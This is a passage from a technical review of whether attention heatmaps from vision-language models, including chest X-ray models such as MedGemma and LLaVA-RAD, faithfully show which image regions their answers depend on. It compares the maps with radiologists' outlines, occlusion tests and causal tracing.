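The probes in the last row have an advantage because they learned from answers already labelled as correct or wrong. A fairer comparison is with a neural network that learned from LLaVA's complete attention maps in all 32 layers, or 18,432 numbers per answer. It reached 72.5%, so the maps contain some information about correctness, but in patterns that a person couldn't easily see.

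*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, posted a month later, describes this network in more detail. It also reports a linear probe on the last internal vector, which reached only 62.0%. The attention maps therefore did better than one probe on internal vectors and much worse than another, and the gap depends on the layer and type of probe.

The later paper does not independently confirm the first. The first paper's seven authors are all among the later paper's nine, and both papers use the same code repository and the same 3,090 items and report the same main results. They amount to one study of three fairly small models.

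The later paper adds that 15% of wrong answers came with a "perfect" map, concentrated on the relevant object, and that 22% of correct answers came with scattered attention. We also need the share of correct answers with a perfect map to judge whether such a map is a sign of a correct answer. It would be uninformative if that share were also 15%, but useful if it were 60%.

### Necessary but uninformative

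Mann and colleagues also hid the 30% of patches that received the most attention. Accuracy fell by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. They conclude that the models need the patches they attend to, but some of the loss could come from hiding any 30% of a picture. Hiding random patches would measure how much.

A model can need the relevant object even when its attention to that object has no correlation with correctness. Suppose a model puts half of its image attention on the relevant object in each of 100 questions and answers 70 correctly. Hiding the object might reduce that to 55, which would show that the model needs it. But because the attention is the same for right and wrong answers, it can't be used to predict which answers are right.

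Many errors can arise after the attention step without changing the map. Attention collects vectors from the image, and the feed-forward blocks then help turn them into a word. Mann and colleagues estimated how much these blocks contribute to the model's preference for the correct word over its closest rival. At the layer where the image has the most effect, the blocks contributed 82.1% in LLaVA, 68.2% in Qwen2-VL and 47.6% in PaliGemma.

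One example is a photograph of a dog on a surfboard, wearing a red collar. Asked whether the dog was wearing a collar, PaliGemma answered "No" despite a very sharp map. Support for "Yes" had grown over the first ten layers, but that gain was gone by layer 14. The model gave its final answer a probability of only 54.6%, so it was close to undecided.

### What averaging and sinks may hide

A possible reply to the study is that the map in the dog example was sharp because of an attention sink, not because of the dog. The map's entropy was 0.321, close to the 0.325 of a map with 90% of its attention on one patch and 10% on another. A dog on a surfboard would normally cover many more than two patches. The map was not exceptional either, ranking only among the sharpest 15% of the dataset.

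Averaging over heads can also hide the few that follow the object. Mann and colleagues tried selecting the heads with the largest direct effect on the output, but attention features still explained at most 8% of the variation in correctness. That maximum was for PaliGemma and corresponds to a weak correlation of about 0.28. In the other two models, attention features explained less than 1% of the variation. However, heads with a large effect on the output are not necessarily the ones that follow the object.

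Liu and colleagues' results suggest that selecting and cleaning attention maps helps locate the evidence. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, attention averaged over all layers separated evidence from other patches with an AUC of 57.0%, while their selected and cleaned maps reached 79.1%. Without the step that removes isolated bright patches, the gain in exact matches shrank by 2.5 points. They attribute these patches to textures that resemble the evidence, but attention sinks would look the same.

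A map that locates the evidence better may not predict correctness better. If the best layers attend to the evidence before wrong answers too, as Liu and colleagues report, cleaning the maps will make those for right and wrong answers look more alike. Cleaning can therefore help predict correctness only in cases where attention goes to different places before right and wrong answers.

When the model skipped a matching letter in the ten-panel test by Gandikota and colleagues, its gaze heads had usually attended most to a different panel. Alzahrani and colleagues also found a difference in attention on counting tasks. Both studies measured attention to a known target rather than how sharp the attention was. On new questions, however, nobody has marked the target in advance, so a user would have to judge whether the bright region is the right one.

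## Chest X-ray heatmaps tested by hiding parts of the image

Some software that reads chest X-rays shows a heatmap next to each finding so that doctors can check which part of the image led to it. Radiologists have outlined findings in several public image collections, so researchers can compare the heatmaps with those outlines. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* describes an early comparison in which heatmaps consistently located disease less well than radiologists did. But a heatmap can match a radiologist's outline even if the model based its answer on another part of the image. Researchers can test whether the answer depended on a part of the X-ray by hiding that part.

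Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) used both kinds of test in *Attention Without Grounding*. They examined three versions of Google's medical model MedGemma-4B (the original, one fine-tuned in layers 15 to 19, and one fine-tuned throughout), the radiology model LLaVA-RAD and the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B. They conclude that none of these models' heatmaps reliably shows what the answer depended on. Their results support this for the maps they drew, but some of the tests are weaker than they seem.

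### Overlap with a radiologist's outline

The first test used 637 X-rays from PadChest, a Spanish collection in which radiologists drew boxes around findings. Sadanandan and Behzadan took the attention from the last text token to MedGemma's 256 image tokens, averaged it over all heads in layers 10 to 20, and kept the tenth with the highest values. They then measured how much of it overlapped with the radiologists' box.

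Any box covers some bright patches by chance, so they also scored three control boxes. In the original MedGemma, coverage was 0.037 for the true box, 0.042 for the same box shifted, 0.048 for a box of random size and 0.052 for a box far from the finding. The true box did no better than the shifted box, but not clearly worse, because its 95% confidence interval (0.031 to 0.044) includes the shifted box's score. Other groups of layers showed the same pattern.

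The second test used 643 samples from CheXlocalize, where radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding pixel by pixel. The researchers used the pointing game, which checks only a map's brightest point, and also measured attribution mass in the mask, the share of the map's total brightness that falls inside the outline. No vision-language model exceeded 22% on this second measure with any of the four ways of drawing the map.

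Most findings cover only a small part of the image, so that figure is less bad than it sounds. The fully fine-tuned MedGemma put 21.4% of its raw attention inside the outline, roughly 1.4 times the share in a shuffled control (about 14.8%). Fine-tuning also raised the pointing score of raw attention from 7.2% to 42.9%. Attention rollout scored 0.3%, and Qwen3-VL's brightest point never fell inside the outline.

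Sadanandan and Behzadan tested whether the measures can detect a good map by applying them to Grad-CAM maps from two convolutional networks trained to classify chest X-rays. Both networks' maps scored better than the shuffled control on every measure. The table compares one network's map with two maps from MedGemma. Average precision measures how well a map ranks pixels inside the outline above those outside.

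| Map | Pointing game | Gain over shuffled | Mass in mask | Gain in average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, raw attention | 21.0% | +12.0 points | 18.9% | +0.107 |
| MedGemma, gradient-times-attention | 39.7% | +17.1 points | 17.6% | +0.103 |
| DenseNet classifier, Grad-CAM | 37.5% | +12.5 points | 20.9% | +0.074 |

The classifier's scores are no better overall than MedGemma's, so the control doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that the failure is specific to vision-language models. It does show that the measures can detect a map with some relation to the finding.

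Classifier heatmaps are not a high standard either. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), the Grad-CAM peak fell inside the outline for 57.5% of 520 findings with a DenseNet and 38.1% with a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for points that radiologists marked. The DenseNet's score ranged from 96.4% for enlarged hearts in one collection to 5.3% for thickening of the lung's lining in another.

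### Hiding one patch at a time

For the causal test, Sadanandan and Behzadan divided each PadChest image into a 16 by 16 grid and greyed out one patch at a time. They recorded the change in the answer's margin, meaning its lead over the alternative:

$$\delta_{r,c}=m_{\text{original}}-m_{\text{hidden}(r,c)} .$$

If "yes" leads "no" by 3.0 on the full image and by 2.4 with a patch hidden, that patch scores 0.6. A negative score means hiding the patch strengthened the answer. One map takes 256 runs of the model, plus the original run. The researchers then ranked the patches by this score and by attention, and computed the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

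| Model | Correlation | Occlusion effect inside the box | Attention inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| MedGemma, five layers fine-tuned | −0.050 | 14.7% | 8.5% |
| MedGemma, all layers fine-tuned | −0.168 | 18.0% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 3.1% | 19.8% |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.5% | 6.6% |

All the confidence intervals exclude zero, but these correlations are tiny. At −0.098, one ranking accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other. On 300 questions from the Vietnamese dataset VinDr-CXR, the three MedGemma versions had correlations of +0.053 to +0.061, so the sign depends on the dataset. The safest reading is that attention and occlusion are nearly unrelated, not that the models attend to the wrong places.

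In MedGemma, the radiologist's box contained a larger share of the occlusion effect than of the attention, so the heatmap understated how much the model used the relevant area. In Qwen3-VL, the box contained a fifth of the attention but hardly any of the occlusion effect, so the heatmap overstated how much the model used that area.

LLaVA-RAD has the only positive correlation in the table, but its map is the least useful as an explanation because the model gave the same answer without the X-ray in 99.1% of cases. Hiding a patch still changed its margins slightly, and a rank correlation uses only the order of these changes. Patches that change a margin of 3.0 by 0.001 and 0.002 count as much as patches that change it by 1 and 2. The positive correlation means that the map's ranking of patches partly matches the order of these small changes, which almost never affected the answer.

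In *Do Clinical VLMs Need Dense Visual Tokens?*, Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout found a related weakness in their own implementation of LLaVA-RAD. When they averaged all 1,369 image tokens into one before passing it to the language model, the quality of the model's reports stayed the same. A single token has no location within the image, so attention over the original patches can't have been essential to those reports.

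### Swapping the patient

Before interpreting a heatmap, it helps to know whether the model's answers depend on the X-ray. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* by keeping the question and replacing the X-ray with another patient's. In one condition, both patients had the finding in question or both lacked it, so the correct answer stayed the same. In the other, only one of the two patients had the finding, so the correct answer was reversed.

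MedGemma-1.5-4B changed 53.5% of its originally correct answers when the truth was reversed. It also changed 23.9% when the truth stayed the same, so the difference attributable to the finding was 29.6 points. A perfect reader would score 100. The differences for the other systems that received the image were:

- 41.8 points for a simple classifier trained on features from RAD-DINO, a vision encoder for X-rays;
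- 30.9 for Gemma-4-26B;
- 22.7 for Qwen3-VL-32B;
- 1.4 for Mistral-Small-4-119B, which is indistinguishable from zero;
- 0 for LLaVA-Med-7B, which said "yes" to every question it answered.

LLaVA-Med gave the same answer for every X-ray, so no heatmap could show which part of an X-ray led to that answer. A heatmap from Gemma or MedGemma might be informative, but the swap test alone can't identify which region affected the answer.

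Lotfinia and colleagues also blacked out either the radiologist's box or an area of equal size elsewhere. The models were no more confident when a correct answer depended on the marked region, so a doctor can't tell from a model's confidence whether its answer is based on that region. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0%, and the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

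### How reliable is the occlusion map?

An occlusion map can have errors of its own, so low agreement with it doesn't necessarily mean the attention map is wrong. One source of error is the fill used to hide part of the image. Because air-filled lung is dark on an X-ray and dense tissue is light, a mid-grey square on the lung could itself look like disease. Sadanandan and Behzadan repeated the test with other fills and never found a positive correlation on PadChest, so the grey fill is unlikely to explain the whole result.

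The size of the patches is a bigger concern. Each covers 0.4% of the image, while an enlarged heart spans dozens of them. Hiding one leaves the rest of the heart visible, so the margin may barely change even if the model relies completely on the heart. Small findings cause a different problem, because hiding one patch removes all of a nodule that lies inside it but only part of a nodule that sits where four patches meet. For Qwen3-VL, the researchers used a coarser 8 by 8 grid to save memory.

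Sadanandan and Behzadan also tried RISE, which hides many random areas at once and scores each patch by the model's average response when that patch stayed visible. RISE and the single-patch maps both measure the effect of hiding parts of the image, but their correlation in MedGemma was only about 0.01. Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute this to the models barely responding to random masking. The low correlation may also mean that the single-patch maps contain little stable signal.

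One way to estimate what a good heatmap would score on this part of the audit is to make two occlusion maps of the same image with different fills and correlate them. If the correlation were 0.25 and the noise in the two maps were independent, even a perfect explanation could be expected to reach a correlation of only about 0.5 with either map. The researchers don't report this figure. They also give no occlusion correlation for the classifiers, although their overview of the protocol says the classifiers pass all three parts. It is therefore unclear what a good heatmap would score.

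The audit includes a stronger test for CheXagent, a model specialized for chest X-rays. Its attention to the image isn't available, so Sadanandan and Behzadan hid the radiologist's entire box and compared the change in the margin with the change from hiding a random region of the same size. On PadChest, the extra effect was 0.038, with a confidence interval that included zero. On VinDr-CXR, it was 0.568 with a grey fill and 0.692 with blurring. The model therefore used the marked region in VinDr-CXR, but not detectably in PadChest. Hiding the whole box avoids the problem of redundant patches, and the same test on MedGemma would help to show whether the attention map or the occlusion map is wrong.

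Insertion and deletion tests also hide more than one patch. A deletion test removes patches from brightest to dimmest on the map, and if the map is good, support for the answer falls quickly. An insertion test starts with everything hidden and reveals the patches in the same order, so support should rise quickly. The score is the area under the curve of support. For the DenseNet, the insertion score was 0.690 with the map's order and 0.666 with a random order. This gap of 0.024 was statistically reliable but no larger than the biggest gap among the five vision-language models tested, so the test gives little reason to prefer the classifier's maps.

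### Averaging and attention sinks

The audit averaged attention over all heads in each group of layers, which can hide the few heads whose attention tracks the finding. Its result applies to the kind of map that ordinary software draws, and a map from selected heads might do better.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also don't mention removing attention sinks. Sinks in the background lower the share of attention inside an outline. If they took half of the attention to the image, a map would score only 50% even if the other half lay entirely on the finding.

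Sinks affect a rank correlation less. The correlations in the table rank patches by whether they support the answer or count against it, so a patch with no effect lands near the middle. A sink with no effect would therefore barely change the correlation, and sinks probably don't explain the original MedGemma's −0.098 unless hiding them strengthened the answer.

The researchers also ranked the patches by the size of the change in margin, whether positive or negative, which puts patches with no effect last. With this ranking, the correlation for the original MedGemma falls to −0.263. If five of the 256 image tokens were sinks with the most attention and the least effect, and the attention and effect rankings of the other 251 were unrelated, the correlation would be only −0.06. It would take 25 such sinks to reach −0.263. Much of the attention seems to go to patches that have little effect in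 either direction, probably too many for a handful of sinks to explain.

Sinks also can't explain why other methods did no better. Gradient-times-attention had a correlation of −0.243 with the same occlusion ranking, and integrated gradients, which doesn't use attention weights, had −0.276. Either all these methods fail on chest X-rays or the occlusion ranking is a poor reference. Repeating the audit with the sinks removed and with larger hidden areas would help decide between these explanations.

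### When an average patient's map does just as well

Many chest findings have a usual location. A heatmap that always highlights the heart for "enlarged heart", regardless of the patient, would overlap well with the radiologists' outlines and easily beat a random box. A stricter control than the random box is a template that averages a finding's location over many patients.

Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad used such templates in a study accepted at MICCAI 2026, a medical imaging conference. According to the Russian-language article *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), they compared maps from MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5 with radiologists' markings. None of the models located findings better than the templates on typical cases. The maps from MAIRA-2 and MedGemma demonstrably followed the individual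 X-ray only when a finding was in an unusual place.

This shows how a bias from the dataset can look like grounding. The models' maps might have depended on the image in typical cases too, but those cases couldn't show this because the template already gave nearly the right location. Reporting scores for unusual cases separately would make overlap tests much more informative.

MAIRA-2 had the best automatic scores, but two radiologists preferred MedGemma's maps, The New Indian Express reports. The reader study covered 124 cases. The researchers suggest that a broader map can be more useful to a radiologist, who also examines the area around a lesion to judge its extent. They also found that the models located disease less well when the input left out the diagnosis. Syed Faizan, the study's principal investigator, said the models may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the map.

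The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the developers of a model that drafts radiology reports, raises a similar objection to strict overlap scores. It argues that attention can be on the right anatomical region without tracing the edge of the lesion. Intersection over union (IoU), one such score, divides the area shared by the map and the lesion's outline by the total area they cover. If a lesion fills four patches and the map marks a block of 16 that contains it, the IoU is only 4/16, or 0.25, although a doctor might find the map adequate. This is a fair objection to IoU, but it doesn't apply to occlusion, which compares the map with the model's behaviour instead of an outline.

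Neither preference nor overlap shows whether the model used the region. In *Cross-modal triage network* (2026), experts graded 116 attention maps from a model that sorts chest X-rays by urgency and considered 54.3% clinically acceptable. Another 26.7% missed the disease altogether, usually because the map was bright on pacemaker leads or other devices. In a separate check of 100 cases, the model's urgency levels agreed with a radiologist's only slightly better than chance (a weighted kappa of 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement).

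The heatmap could highlight the pacemaker leads for two reasons. Their high contrast may draw attention regardless of the question, or the model may have learned that patients with pacemakers are often more seriously ill. Erasing the leads should hardly change the urgency level in the first case, but should lower it in the second. The map would then be accurate in showing that the model relied on the pacemaker, even though a pacemaker is a bad reason to rate a case as more urgent.

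### Maps that passed a test of this kind

*Decompose, Look, and Reason* provides the strongest contrast. Masking the regions its map marked reduced the model's correct answers on the 191 questions of V* Bench by about 90, to roughly the level of guessing. Random masks reduced them by about 12.

This test is easier to pass than the X-ray audit for several reasons. The questions concern small objects in large photographs, so covering one spot can remove all the evidence. The map also comes from a separate component rather than the language model's ordinary attention. This component collects image information for each reasoning step, and training rewarded it for matching another vision model's map. Covering the region marked by an independent object detector might have caused the same collapse, because hiding the object removes the evidence whichever part of the model normally uses it. To test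 the component itself, one could block only its access to the region and leave the image intact.

*AnswerMap* also passed a deletion test, as the figures in the first section show. It avoids attention entirely. The model judges horizontal and vertical strips of the image one at a time, and the value of a cell is the product of the "yes" probabilities for its row and its column:

$$M_{ij}=p_i^{\text{row}}\,p_j^{\text{column}} .$$

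If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for a row and 0.8 for a column, the cell where they cross gets the product, 0.72; with 0.9 and 0.1, it gets 0.09. An 8 by 8 map takes 16 runs, compared with 65 for an occlusion map of the same size. Occlusion measures whether a region is necessary, while *AnswerMap* measures whether a strip is sufficient, so a finding visible in two places can be bright on an AnswerMap but not show up on an occlusion map.

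In the three other models tested, hiding the marked cells changed 45.8% to 51.1% of correct answers on TextVQA, while hiding random cells changed 7.4% to 9.6%. Occlusion maps came within a percentage point of the method in all three models, so the method's main advantage there is that it needs less computation.

The method could work poorly on X-rays. If the left and right lungs each had a finding at a different height, the heatmap would also highlight the two empty cells where the findings' rows and columns cross. Judging whether a heart is enlarged requires comparing its width with the chest's, which is impossible in a narrow vertical strip. The paper includes one medical model, Lingshu-7B, but tests it on photographs.

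A map can pass a deletion test even when the model's answer is false. When Qwen3-VL-4B correctly answered that an object was present, hiding the region marked by *AnswerMap* changed the answer in 41.0% of cases, compared with 1.4% for a random region. When the model wrongly answered that an absent object was present, hiding the marked region changed the answer even more often, in 69.5% of cases, compared with 11.2% for a random region. In a clinic, such a map could correctly show which shadow led to a wrong diagnosis.

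The subject matter may explain some of the gap between these results and the X-ray audits. *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?*, a study of eight medical models, finds that they often fail to ground their answers in clinically relevant regions, and contrasts this with earlier work in which models succeeded on everyday scenes.

Results can also differ between images for the same model, as Song, Wang and colleagues report in *Visual attention faithfulness in vision-language models is heterogeneous* (2026). According to the summary in *AnswerMap*, there is often a mode in which no single attended region is necessary. An average over a dataset would then mix images where the map marks essential evidence with images where the model has several sources of evidence. Publishing the spread of scores as well as the average would show how common each case is.

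If the model didn't use the region a radiologist outlined, a faithful heatmap should be dim there and would wrongly get a low overlap score. Overlap scores would be fairer if they covered only cases where hiding the outlined region changes the model's answer.

### Tracing causes inside the vision encoder

Hiding pixels changes everything the model computes from them. Causal tracing instead changes one internal vector at a time. Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, applied it to the vision encoder of CLIP, using everyday photographs with a description and a box around the object described. They ran the model on the clean image, then on a noisy version, and then on the noisy version again with one token's vector in one layer replaced by its value from the clean run. With $s$ as the similarity between image and description, the contribution of token $t$ in layer $l$ is

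$$\Gamma_{l,t}=\frac{s_{\text{restored}}-s_{\text{noisy}}}{s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{noisy}}} .$$

If noise lowers the similarity from 0.30 to 0.20 and restoring one vector brings it back to 0.25, that vector's contribution is 0.5.

Across 100 images, the correlation between a token's contribution and its overlap with the box was 0.062. In six larger vision-language models, the average correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.09. The researchers conclude that the tokens with the most causal influence often lie outside the object.

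Their measure of overlap makes this hard to judge. They use the IoU of a single patch and the whole box, which is small even for a patch entirely inside the box. If the box covers 20 patches, each patch within it has an IoU of 1/20, or 0.05. One of their examples is a token with a contribution of 0.718 and an IoU of only 0.049, but a patch fully inside a box of about 20 patches would have exactly that value. The share of the patch that lies inside the box would be a better measure. (Some of their other influential tokens had no overlap at all, which can't be explained this way.)

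Tokens outside the object may matter because they can hold information from elsewhere in the image. In CLIP, high-norm patches on plain background contain information about the whole image, so restoring one could recover much of the similarity score. Attention also mixes the patches' vectors, so the vector at a background position could have a large causal effect because of information that came from the object.

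Tracing gives limited evidence about which pixels an answer depends on. Kumar S and colleagues measure where influential information is located inside the encoder, while an occlusion map measures which parts of the picture that information depends on. Running both on the same images would show whether background tokens that contribute heavily stop doing so when the object is hidden.
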